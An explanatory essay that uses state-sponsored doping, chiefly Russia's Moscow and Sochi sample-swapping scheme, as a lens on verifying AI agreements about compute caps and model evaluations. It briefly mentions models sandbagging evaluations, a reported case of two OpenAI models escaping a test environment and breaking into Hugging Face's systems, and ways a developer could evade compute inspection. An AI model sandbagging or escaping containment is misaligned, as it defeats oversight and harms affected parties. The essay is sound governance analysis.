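# What state-sponsored doping scandals teach about verifying compliance with AI agreements

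## What must a doping test and an AI agreement each verify?

Athletes dope when they use prohibited substances or methods, usually to gain strength, endurance or faster recovery. Sports authorities look for doping by analysing urine and blood. In state-sponsored doping, a government, or officials acting for one, organises the drug use or shields the athletes from detection. The best-documented recent case is Russia, where officials used the national testing agency and the Moscow laboratory to hide positive results.

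Governments and companies are discussing agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that might cap the computing power used for a single AI model, or require developers to test a model before releasing it. Any such agreement needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping its promise without relying on its word. Sport has attempted this across borders for decades. Nearly every state in the world has signed up, and some of them cheated. Sport's record is therefore useful evidence of what happens when a government has a reason to break the rules and also helps enforce them.

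### Who runs anti-doping

Pavot (2025), in *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport*, traces the anti-doping system to 1967, when the International Olympic Committee started testing after the deaths of two cyclists, one at the 1960 Rome Olympics and one in the 1967 Tour de France. Each sport then wrote its own rules. This arrangement lasted until 1998, when a drug scandal around the Festina cycling team caused a crisis of confidence. A conference in Lausanne the next year led to the creation of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA).

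WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, with its main office in Montreal. Governments and the sports movement share control of it and each pay half its costs. It writes the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), which sports bodies and national agencies sign, approves laboratories, and monitors whether the signatories apply the rules. A private foundation cannot bind a state, so in 2005 states adopted a UNESCO treaty that commits them to putting the Code into effect. The treaty now has 192 parties. Pavot considers it weak because states report on their own measures every two years and face no sanction under it if they fall short. The pressure on states comes through the Code instead. Since 2018 WADA has run a compliance programme with audits and site visits, and countries have lost the right to compete under their own flag and anthem.

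WADA mostly supervises testing that others carry out. In each country a national agency tests athletes; Russia's is RUSADA. International federations test the leading athletes in their sports. Some federations, and the International Olympic Committee, delegate their testing to the International Testing Agency, which was founded in 2018. About 30 accredited laboratories analyse the samples. The national agency is a private non-profit organisation in some countries and a public authority set up by law in others. Either way, it is subject to its own country's law, and many agencies are funded largely by their governments.

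### One urine sample from start to finish

A national anti-doping agency decides whom to test and when by weighing the demands of the sport, the athlete's recent results and any tips. Leading athletes have to file their whereabouts in advance, including one hour each day when they must be available for testing, so testers can arrive without warning.

A doping control officer from the agency tells the rower about the test, and from then on someone from the officer's team keeps her in sight. She picks a sealed cup from several and provides at least 90 millilitres of urine while a woman from the team watches. She then chooses a kit with two numbered bottles, pours at least 30 millilitres into the B bottle and at least 60 into the A bottle, and closes both caps herself. Nobody should be able to reopen a cap without visibly damaging it. The officer checks that the leftover urine is not too dilute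 to analyse, and the officer and the rower both sign a form.

The agency's copy of that form has the rower's name. The laboratory's copy has only the bottle number and a few facts such as her sport and sex, so the chemists do not know whose urine they are testing. A courier takes the bottles to the laboratory, and a written record tracks each person who handles them. This documented control, called custody, is meant to show that nobody changed or replaced the sample on the way.

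At the laboratory, staff inspect the seals, open the A bottle and put the B bottle into cold storage unopened. They start by screening a small portion of the urine with instruments that separate its compounds and identify them by mass, which lets the chemists look for hundreds of substances at once. Most samples show nothing, and the laboratory reports them as negative. If screening points to a substance, staff take a fresh portion from the same A bottle and test for that suspected substance with a more exacting analysis, called confirmation.

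The laboratory enters its result in WADA's central database, ADAMS, where both the agency and WADA can see it. The agency matches the sample number to the rower's name, checks whether she had medical permission for the drug and whether anyone broke procedure, and then tells her the result. She can demand an analysis of the B sample, which she or a representative can attend. The case ends if the B sample does not confirm the finding. Otherwise, the agency can bring a charge, and the dispute may go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, where WADA can also appeal.

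Athletes answer for whatever is in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it, so a test has to establish only that a particular substance was in a particular person on a particular day. This finding is sound only if the urine is the athlete's own, the bottle the chemists open holds what the athlete poured into it, the chemists read their instruments honestly, and the entry in the ADAMS database matches the reading. The agency vouches for the collection, and the laboratory vouches for the analysis and the entry. WADA sends laboratories trial samples of known content to check their competence, but in an ordinary case its staff see only the database entry. The B bottle adds limited assurance because it is meant to protect the athlete against a mistake with the A bottle, and it normally sits in the same laboratory.

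### What an AI inspector would have to observe

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the side that must demonstrate its compliance the "prover" and the side that examines the evidence the "verifier". Plainer terms are "inspected party" and "inspector". The two kinds of promise that matter most for the comparison with sport are those about compute and those about the AI models themselves. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models, and the work those chips do.

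A compute agreement might forbid any training run above a set size. Developers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations, and the sum is simple:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, they perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is 10²⁵. To check a declared figure, an inspector has to know how many chips the developer used, how many useful operations each performed per second, and for how long. A developer could understate any of these. It could also declare one large run as three small ones, or claim that the chips were doing inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model. Counting chips and metering electricity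 would not be enough to expose a false claim of inference, because the inspector also needs to know what the chips were used for.

The same agreement might forbid undeclared data centres. This promise is harder to check, because an inspector can visit every site on the list and learn nothing about a site that is missing from it. She needs an independent estimate of how many advanced chips a country has made or bought, so that she can check whether the declared sites account for all of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives reasons to think such a count is possible. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and large training runs need large physical installations. The board also notes gaps in this approach, since smugglers can move chips and a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

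Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst on two further points. They assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as giant ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same number of operations produces a far more capable model. If algorithms do improve this quickly, a fixed cap on operations will allow more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

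A duty on models looks closer to a doping test. Typically, a developer promises not to release a model until it has passed an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves. An inspector would have to confirm that the model reached the agreed result on the agreed evaluation before release, and that the model now in use is the one that was tested. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives a similar example of what parties might want to prove, namely that the model running on certain chips is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. Amodo, the engineering firm that wrote it, builds tools for such verification and so has an interest in their adoption.

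AI evaluation is less like urine testing when it comes to the measurement itself, because a chemist looks for a known molecule while an evaluator looks for an ability. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator did not try hard enough to bring it out, or that the model held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that present methods for studying the inner workings of AI models cannot reliably verify them to an outside party, but it counts compliance with evaluation protocols among the things an inspector could verify today or in the near future. An inspector may well be able to confirm that a test took place as agreed and still not know whether the model is safe.

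An AI agreement should also be careful about tying duties to a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to publish, so a duty that begins at release would not have covered it.

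### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on a few principles and on holding talks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

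They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The two men probably did not mean quite the same thing, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control of the technology. The most concrete point came a day later, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how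 this would work. It is also an awkward place to begin, because Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and to a limited degree even after five years of serious effort.

Ten days before Shenzhen, governments and companies signed a text that Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a shared declaration. The lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Canadian list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) has six countries and ten companies, and remains open to new signatories. Neither the United States nor China is on either list.

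The signatories promise to share information about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. The declaration contains no limit on compute, no inspectors and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Readers who come from sport will notice that each country's own competent authorities oversee compliance with its safety standards, alongside third-party evaluation.

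Some of the strongest pressure for verification has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces the full text, which had 1,224 signatures at the time. The signatories think that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. The signatories want the means to slow down, but as Nolan stresses, they do not ask anyone to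 slow down now.

No agreement between states appears to have a working inspection system for AI yet. The US-China understandings, as the two governments have described them, include none. China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has little institutional structure. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen international bodies and instruments on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and gave the Chinese proposal one point out of five. They did not score inspection. The EU's AI Act got all five points and lets the European Commission evaluate companies' models, but it is law within one bloc, not an agreement between rival states to inspect one another.

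Part of the reason is technical. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about the work done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for building checks into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips for recomputation, which means rerunning a declared piece of AI work to see whether the result matches. This would be much harder to do in a data centre whose owner wants the inspection to fail than in a friendly laboratory.

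### Matching the two systems

The pairings below are an analogy. No treaty assigns these roles in AI, and some of the matches are loose.

| In anti-doping | Possible counterpart in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | The AI developer, with its data centres | A developer can move its work to another site or country |
| Urine sample | Records and measurements of chip use, or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) | Anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly, so developers guard them closely |
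| Accredited laboratory | The evaluator who tests the model, or the trusted chips that repeat declared work | Evaluators have no shared list of known substances to look for |
| National agency | A national AI authority | In a treaty between states, its own government is one of the parties under inspection |
| WADA | An international inspectorate | None exists |

The fourth row is the reason for the comparison. The rower's own country collected her urine, and often a laboratory in that country analysed it. WADA wrote the rules and read the results. This arrangement is cheap and respects sovereignty, and it works tolerably well as long as the government cares more about catching cheats than winning medals. Governments would probably be more tempted to hide a breach of an AI agreement. When Bessent praised the understanding with China, he also said that American AI laboratories needed to keep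 their technological lead. A national authority that found one of those laboratories in breach of a treaty would have to report it to the country's main rival.

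## How did Russia turn positive doping tests into negative ones?

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of the Moscow laboratory, told the *New York Times* that dozens of Russian athletes at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi had belonged to a state-run doping programme. WADA gave Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor and sports arbitrator, 57 days to investigate. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016), published in July, confirmed the substance of the story. McLaren was also surprised to find a simpler and longer-running scheme behind the one-off operation at Sochi. The Moscow laboratory had hidden positive results from nearly every sport on the orders of the sports ministry. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016), published that December, added evidence and corrected several details.

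Russian coaches had been doping athletes long before the ministry took control. They sold steroids to their own athletes, and corrupt doping control officers warned athletes of coming tests or let someone else provide the urine. By 2011 these methods seemed inadequate. Russia had done badly at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver and would host the next Winter Games in 2014, and WADA's methods were improving faster than the coaches' knowledge of them. From late 2011, if an athlete's other precautions failed and a sample tested positive, staff at the Moscow laboratory could still report it as negative. McLaren calls this the "disappearing positive methodology".

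### Hiding a positive in Moscow

The scheme started when the screening of an A sample pointed to a banned drug. The chemists stopped work at that point, where an honest laboratory would have gone on to confirm the result. They wrote down the bottle number, the collection date, and the athlete's sex, sport and event, and sent these details to a go-between called the "liaison person". The liaison gave the bottle number to RUSADA, which looked up the athlete's name on the collection form.

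The liaison then sent the name and the result to Yuri Nagornykh, the deputy sports minister. Nagornykh asked coaches and sports officials about the athlete and answered with one of two code words. "Quarantine" meant the laboratory should finish the analysis as normal, and "save" meant the chemists should do nothing more. After a "save", staff entered a negative result in ADAMS and altered the laboratory database to match, so an inspector who compared the two records would have found that they agreed.

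McLaren reproduces an exchange from October 2013 that shows how quickly this could happen. One evening a chemist listed suspicious samples, mostly from St Petersburg, giving little more than bottle numbers, sex and sport. Rodchenkov forwarded the list before dawn and complained of "mayhem" in the martial arts. By early afternoon the liaison, Alexey Velikodniy, had replied with names, dates of birth and competition results. He wanted eleven samples saved, including four from track cyclists who had used EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. He even saved a Paralympic skier whose name he had not found. He sent four samples to quarantine, three from French, Croatian and Azerbaijani athletes and one from a blind judo fighter whose urine contained marijuana.

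Nagornykh tended to save medal winners and promising athletes, while 88% of the foreigners went to quarantine. During the 2013 athletics world championships in Moscow, the instruction was "All foreigners – quarantine!" The quarantined cases probably also gave the laboratory some cover, since a laboratory that never reported a positive test would have looked odd. Laboratory staff understood that they should save the best Russian athletes automatically. Officials discussed these athletes by telephone or in person, so the athletes seldom appear in the emails.

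The laboratory also helped athletes avoid testing positive at all. Rodchenkov developed a mixture of three steroids dissolved in alcohol, whisky for the men and vermouth for the women. Athletes swished it around their mouths and spat it out, which shortened the time the drugs were detectable. Before competitions abroad, where Moscow could not change the results, his laboratory tested athletes repeatedly to see whether the traces would fade in time. Anyone who would still test positive could stay at home. No Russian tested positive during the 2012 London Olympics, although the International Olympic Committee (IOC) later found steroids in stored samples from those Games.

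### Why a false entry was not enough

A false entry in ADAMS did not change the urine sample itself. WADA required laboratories to keep negative samples for three months, so during that time the Moscow laboratory stored each hidden positive in two bottles that another laboratory could test. Rodchenkov's staff assumed that nobody would ask for them.

In the months before the 2012 London Games, WADA ordered tests on 56 Russian athletes, which produced 67 samples. On 27 September that year, it told the Moscow laboratory to send the samples to an accredited laboratory in Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten of the athletes had given samples containing drugs. He had clean urine stored for eight of them, so he emptied their A bottles and refilled them with it. He added water, salt, sediment or instant coffee to the clean urine until it looked like the urine in the B bottle and had a similar density.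 He could not replace the urine in the B bottles because nobody in Moscow yet knew how to remove their caps without breaking them.

The shipment to Lausanne therefore contained eight pairs of bottles in which the A sample was clean and the B sample was not. One of the two athletes without clean urine, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, tested positive in both bottles. Testing the B bottles of the other eight would have exposed the mismatch, but the Lausanne laboratory destroyed the samples in March 2013, in what it said was an error, before anyone had tested them.

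McLaren thinks this episode changed the scheme. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, had been trying to open the B bottles since 2011, and the work now became urgent. By February 2013 its officers could take off a cap and screw it back on, and they tried this in Moscow on two cyclists' samples. Rodchenkov's team then swapped a few samples at the World University Games in Kazan that July. After the athletics world championships in August, the team replaced the urine of at least four Russian athletes before sending the samples abroad.

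At the same time, the laboratory stopped using official, numbered bottles for its private tests. Before London, each of these bottles had needed a false entry in ADAMS and left evidence that an auditor could find. In 2013 athletes instead brought their urine in baby bottles and Coke bottles with their names written on them.

### The Sochi operation

Foreign scientists worked in the Sochi laboratory during the Olympics, and Rodchenkov's staff could not halt an analysis or invent a result in front of them, so the Russians needed the urine to be clean before the analysis began.

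Preparations started months earlier. Irina Rodionova, deputy director of the sports ministry's training centre for the national teams, collected urine from athletes when they were off the drugs. Each athlete gave up to four or five portions at various times of day. The Moscow laboratory checked that the urine was clean, and the FSB took it to a building next to the Sochi laboratory. Rodchenkov asked to see the store because he worried it would be in disorder. He found three or four full-size freezers holding shopping bags, each labelled with an athlete's surname.

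A spreadsheet listed 37 athletes whose samples the team would swap automatically. When these athletes gave a sample during the Games, they photographed the doping control form and sent the picture to Rodionova, who passed the bottle number to Rodchenkov. An FSB officer, Evgeny Blokhin, fetched the athlete's clean urine from the freezer and left it to thaw, because heating could have damaged it. Rodchenkov's deputy then added table salt or water until the urine's specific gravity (its density relative to water) was close to the figure on the form.

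The Russian samples came to the laboratory late in the day. Evgeny Kudryatsev, who registered them, was the only employee with access to the long-term store for the B bottles. He wheeled the B bottles into the store, slipped those of the protected athletes into his coat pocket, and took the A bottles to the room where staff divided urine into portions for testing. After months of planning, the Russians had drilled a hole through the wall of this room to an ordinary room outside the laboratory's secure area. Around midnight, when the foreigners had left, Kudryatsev passed each protected athlete's A and B bottles through the hole.

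Blokhin, who had a pass to the building as an employee of its maintenance contractor, was waiting on the other side with Rodchenkov. He took the B bottles away and brought them back within two hours with the caps off. The team replaced the urine in both bottles with the clean urine, closed them and pushed them back through the hole. The next morning the foreign scientists and their Russian colleagues could analyse the samples honestly, and no Russian athlete tested positive at the Games.

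The plan worked less well for athletes Rodionova added at the last moment. The women's ice hockey players were not on the original list, and Rodchenkov doubted that all of them had clean urine in the freezers. Two of their samples turned out to contain male DNA.

This hour-by-hour account comes mainly from Rodchenkov, and no witness told McLaren they had seen the FSB take off a cap. But the physical evidence fits it. Besides the DNA evidence, McLaren's experts found tool marks inside the caps and urine with salt levels that a healthy body could not produce. They did not find Rodchenkov's fingerprints or DNA on the bottles.

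### Swapping becomes routine

After Sochi, the foreign scientists went home and the Moscow laboratory could again carry out the ministry's orders, but it kept using the FSB's technique because WADA had shown in 2012 that it might ask for any sample. According to Rodchenkov, the FSB's cap team came to the laboratory about once a month in 2014, and staff replaced the urine in 5 to 20 samples each time. They did this for leading athletes, but for lesser ones they still relied on a false entry and waited for the 90 days to pass.

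Both methods became harder in January 2014, when WADA began requiring laboratories to enter every athlete's steroid profile in ADAMS. The profile consists of the levels of several natural steroids in the urine and the ratios between them. It stays fairly stable for years in a healthy person, so a sudden change suggests doping or someone else's urine. The laboratory responded with a catalogue of clean urine, sorted by code, from which staff could pick a sample that resembled the athlete's usual profile. In a May 2015 email about a boxer, the instructions were to dilute sample GG8053 by half and add salt.

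In other cases the staff lied about the profile or left it out. They reported a testosterone ratio of 1.3 for one well-known female athlete, when the laboratory's own records showed it was above 6. After the national weightlifting championships in August 2014, a message to Velikodniy described eight lifters as "testosterone lovers". ADAMS has a test result for each of them, but no steroid profile.

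The largest emergency came in December 2014, after the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about doping in Russian athletics. On 9 December WADA told the laboratory to keep every sample it had taken since 10 September. Two days later the ministry warned Rodchenkov that inspectors were coming. He listed 37 stored samples that he knew contained drugs. He thought he could defend six of them as too weak to report, and he handed ten from prominent boxers to RUSADA because he could not swap them, which left 21 samples.

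Nagornykh promised to send "the magicians", meaning the FSB team, and they opened the bottles on 12 December. There was no time to collect clean urine from all the athletes, so the staff used whatever urine matched and sometimes mixed samples from two people. They also destroyed older samples that the rules no longer required them to keep. In his first report, McLaren put the number destroyed at about 8,000, far more than the 1,417 earlier investigators had established. When the WADA team arrived on 17 December, it found about 3,000 samples in a store with room for 8,000 to 10,000.

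The false reporting continued until August 2015, when a WADA commission was already investigating Russian athletics. Nagornykh thought it had become too risky and wanted to stop that year, but Rodionova talked him out of it. WADA suspended the laboratory in November.

### What the numbers count

Several large figures in McLaren's reports are easy to confuse. The July figures grew as his team worked through more than 4,000 spreadsheets.

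| July 2016 | December 2016 | What McLaren counted |
|---|---|---|
| 643 | More than 1,000 | Positive screens |
| 577 | More than 800 | Ministry orders to save or quarantine a sample |
| 312 | More than 500 | Positive screens that the laboratory entered as negative in ADAMS |
| No figure | More than 1,231 | Russian samples that the laboratory reported to the ministry as containing a banned substance, and then entered as negative or did not enter at all |
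| No figure | 695 Russians and 19 foreigners | Athletes whose details he sent to WADA for the sports federations |
| No figure | More than 1,000 Russians | Athletes who took part in the concealment or benefited from it |

The figure of 643 includes foreigners and less promising Russians whose samples the laboratory went on to analyse properly, so it is not a count of hidden positives. Nor is the breakdown by sport in the July report, which lists 139 cases in athletics, 117 in weightlifting and smaller numbers in 27 other named sports, along with groups for Paralympic and non-Olympic sports. These add up to 577, the number of ministry orders, and the ministry could order the laboratory either to hide a positive or to analyse the sample properly.

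A positive screen is also weaker evidence of doping than a confirmed positive. Some of the athletes may have had medical permission, some had only small traces in their urine, and some had taken drugs such as marijuana that the rules forbid only during competition. McLaren allows for this and still believes that the vast majority of the positive screens would have led to a doping case. He did not try to prove a case against any individual. He counted 246 athletes who may have known that they were helping to deceive the testers, for example because they had handed over clean urine before Sochi. He could not tell whether the rest knew.

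The totals may also be too low. McLaren never had access to the laboratory's servers, and his counts depend heavily on emails in which the leading athletes rarely appear.

### Who gave the orders?

McLaren concluded that the ministry "directed, controlled and oversaw" the scheme with the active help of the FSB, and he says he included only findings he considered proved beyond reasonable doubt. His evidence is stronger for some levels of the chain of command than for others.

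The evidence is strongest for the messages between the laboratory and the liaison. Rodchenkov handed over thousands of documents, and specialists recovered deleted files from his hard drives and checked when they were created. Much of this evidence came from the man whose account it supported, but McLaren's team could check his emails against ADAMS, WADA's own database. Rodchenkov could not have altered ADAMS from the United States to match them. When the team looked up the bottle numbers, they found negative results for samples in which, according to the emails, the laboratory had detected a drug.

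The IOC's retests provided another check. Rodchenkov had lists of the drugs his laboratory had found in athletes shortly before the London Games. The IOC had already retested the London samples of 16 of these athletes before McLaren gave it their names. Four had tested positive for a steroid that the lists recorded for them, a match that would have been hard for a forger to arrange.

The evidence of Nagornykh's role comes from both documents and testimony. McLaren writes that his team could follow many chains of messages from the laboratory through the liaison to the deputy minister and back. But the October 2013 exchange stops at Velikodniy, and Rodchenkov's testimony is the source for how Nagornykh set up the arrangement and what he said at their meetings. Some details support Rodchenkov. Velikodniy worked for the training centre, but Rodchenkov said Velikodniy's office was three doors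 from Nagornykh's. An earlier liaison, Natalia Zhelanova, was a ministry official and used her ministry email address at least twice to write about samples.

The case against the minister, Vitaly Mutko, depends more heavily on evidence from Rodchenkov. He told McLaren that Nagornykh had said Mutko knew everything, and that he himself had discussed the Sochi plan with Mutko in person. His diary records several meetings with the minister before and during the Games, but the entries don't prove what the two men discussed. The strongest documentary evidence is a set of emails about a foreign footballer in the Russian league. They attribute the decision to save him to "VL", the initials of Mutko's first name and patronymic. Mutko was also president of the Russian football federation.

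McLaren had stronger evidence that the FSB was present at the Sochi laboratory than that its leaders had ordered the operation. Blokhin's name is on the list of people with access to the laboratory, witnesses saw him arrive as others were leaving for the night, and a photograph shows him in Rodchenkov's office. Rodchenkov said that he had signed on as an FSB agent, with the code name "Kuts", when he became laboratory director. McLaren found no messages between Blokhin and his superiors, and he wrote that he could not say whether the highest level of the FSB or the state had approved the operation.

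McLaren did not interview anyone living in Russia for the July report. During an earlier investigation, he had found that people there were afraid to talk and that meetings with officials were of little use. His choice is understandable given his deadline, but it meant he had not put his findings to most of the accused. He did receive a long, unsolicited written account from one important government representative. In the autumn he met the new sports minister and the head of a new Russian anti-doping commission. He and Mutko failed to agree on a meeting.

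### Russia's response

The Russian government suspended Nagornykh, Zhelanova and Rodionova immediately after the July report and had dismissed them by December. McLaren read this as implicit confirmation of its findings. The dismissals were a concession of a kind, but a government might dismiss three officials to avoid admitting anything about the people above them, and Mutko, their minister, had meanwhile become deputy prime minister. Similarly, McLaren had already suspected that the organisers designed the scheme so that they could blame the laboratory's chemists if it came to light.

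Russia's Investigative Committee, which answers to the president, sealed the Moscow laboratory's sample store. It held more than 300 samples that McLaren wanted to examine, but neither he nor WADA could get them out.

Russian sports bodies disputed the findings when their own interests were at stake. In August 2016 the Russian Paralympic Committee told CAS that McLaren's sworn statement was "not proven" and "one-sided". It had the chance to cross-examine him but did not, and it called no evidence of its own, so the arbitrators treated his account as uncontradicted. McLaren emphasized this. It shows that the committee had no ready answer, but not that it accepted his account.

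According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the Moscow laboratory data that WADA retrieved in 2019, and argued that it was not responsible if someone had. This later case was about those data rather than the original scheme, but RUSADA's second argument matters for any system that relies on national bodies, because RUSADA was answerable to WADA for evidence that other Russian authorities could control.

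### Where each safeguard failed

- Anonymity failed just after the screening. The bottle numbers hid the names only from the chemists, who had no particular use for them, and RUSADA told the ministry. At Sochi the athletes gave their own numbers away.

- Honest reporting failed next, when the laboratory sent its finding to the ministry and waited for instructions. WADA received only what was left after a Russian official had made his choice. An AI evaluator that took a failed test to its own government before telling an international inspectorate would offer that government the same choice.

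- The physical seals held until early 2013, and they held well enough to frighten Rodchenkov. Once the FSB could open the caps, the B bottle was no longer a check on the A bottle.

- Outside observers had the most effect. Their presence at Sochi ruled out the cheap method and forced the Russians into one that needed freezers, a hole in a wall and a security service. But they did not watch the laboratory at night, and Rodchenkov said that the FSB followed one WADA observer so that the team would have warning if he came back. The surprise inspection of December 2014 failed for a more ordinary reason. The inspectors needed visas, and to get them they had to ask Russia for letters of invitation.

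## How have other countries and sports bodies got round testing?

Russian officials falsified results, first by changing database entries and later by tampering with the samples themselves. Others have got round testing without falsifying laboratory results. East German doctors tested their own athletes in secret and kept home those who would fail. Leaders of world athletics' governing body took money to delay Russian doping cases. In China and the United States, the dispute is over whether national bodies were too ready to excuse athletes who had tested positive.

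### East Germany tested its athletes first

East Germany had 17 million people and little international standing in the 1960s, and its leaders saw sport as a quick, cheap way to gain prestige. Franke and Berendonk's *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (1997) reconstructs the country's doping programme from more than 150 documents that survived the state's collapse. These include secret doctoral theses from an army medical academy and reports that sports doctors wrote for the Stasi, the secret police.

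Doctors gave steroid tablets to male athletes from 1966 and to women from 1968. The women's performance improved most. One shot-putter threw about two metres further after eleven weeks on two tablets a day, although she had already been training for almost 14 years.

By 1974 this success had become risky. Organisers had announced steroid tests for that year's European Athletics Championships in Rome, and a positive result would have embarrassed a government that officially condemned doping. On 23 October a commission of the ruling party's Central Committee approved a secret nine-page plan. It made the drugs part of normal training, put the state's Sports Medical Service in charge of supplying them, and ordered research into avoiding detection. The research programme was later named State Plan Theme 14.25. Officials seem to have destroyed every copy they knew about, but one that the Stasi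 had made a few days earlier survived.

The laboratory at Kreischa, in Saxony, had accreditation from the International Olympic Committee to catch athletes who doped. After the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive abroad in 1977, the East German government used the laboratory to prevent more positive tests abroad. Every athlete had to give a urine sample a few days before leaving for a competition with doping controls. The laboratory analysed the sample and telephoned the result in code to Manfred Höppner, the deputy director of the Sports Medical Service. Athletes who tested positive stayed at home. Officials called this the "departure control" and applied it strictly enough to exclude some prominent athletes at the last minute.

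The doctors also planned when each athlete should stop taking the tablets. For the last weeks before a competition, they switched the athlete to testosterone injections. The body produces testosterone naturally, and the tests of the 1970s could not identify the injections as doping. The Olympic authorities introduced a test for testosterone doping only in the early 1980s. A Cologne laboratory later examined unused urine from the 1980 Moscow Olympics and found that 7.1% of all the women's samples, regardless of country, would have failed that test.

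An observer at the competition could have watched every step and found nothing wrong, because the athletes gave their own urine, the seals held and the chemists reported their results accurately. The Moscow laboratory later used the same kind of screening. To catch athletes who stop doping in time to test clean, testers have to visit during training. Berendonk, a discus finalist at the 1968 Olympics, proposed this early on, but sports authorities ignored the idea for almost two decades. Results in the women's throwing events fell sharply after some testing of this kind began in 1989. The East German programme collapsed at almost the same time, though, so the new tests may not explain the whole decline.

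The files leave little doubt that the programme existed and that the party leadership approved it, but its size is less certain. According to Franke and Berendonk, each year the programme treated more than 2,000 athletes who were preparing for international competitions, plus many juniors. For the whole period, Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes* gives a total of about 15,000 athletes, while Gymnastics History, also drawing on Stasi files, gives roughly 10,000.

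It is also hard to say how many athletes knew what they were taking. Weightlifters usually did, but girls of 14 or younger on the swimming team swallowed "vitamin pills" in front of their coaches and could not take them home. Franke told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that trainers instructed young athletes to take one blue pill, one yellow one and so on.

### World athletics sold delays to Russian athletes

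The international athletics federation, then called the IAAF and now World Athletics, ran a programme that the Moscow laboratory could not easily defeat. It recorded each leading athlete's blood values over several years in a "biological passport", and a suspicious change could lead to a ban even if no test found a drug. Because the federation held the data itself, anyone who wanted to suppress a passport case against a Russian athlete needed help from inside the federation.

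In late 2011, Lamine Diack, president of the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF) from 1999 to 2015, involved his personal legal adviser, Habib Cissé, in handling the Russian cases. Officials of the Russian athletics federation learned which athletes were under suspicion, and athletes then paid for protection from bans. Liliya Shobukhova, who had won the London and Chicago marathons, paid €450,000 and ran at the 2012 Olympics. She was still banned in 2014, and was refunded €300,000 through a company in Singapore.

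The refund left a bank record as evidence of a service that nobody should have been selling. In September 2020 a court in Paris convicted Diack of corruption and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended. It also convicted his son Papa Massata Diack, Cissé, the federation's former anti-doping director Gabriel Dollé, and two Russians. One of the Russians, Valentin Balakhnichev, had been president of the Russian athletics federation while also serving as treasurer of the international one.

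Diack admitted that he had slowed down the Russian cases but denied corruption. He said he wanted to protect the federation's finances, because a wave of Russian bans would have frightened off a sponsor. He appealed against the verdict and died in 2021. Even by his own account, the head of the supervising body delayed cases for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

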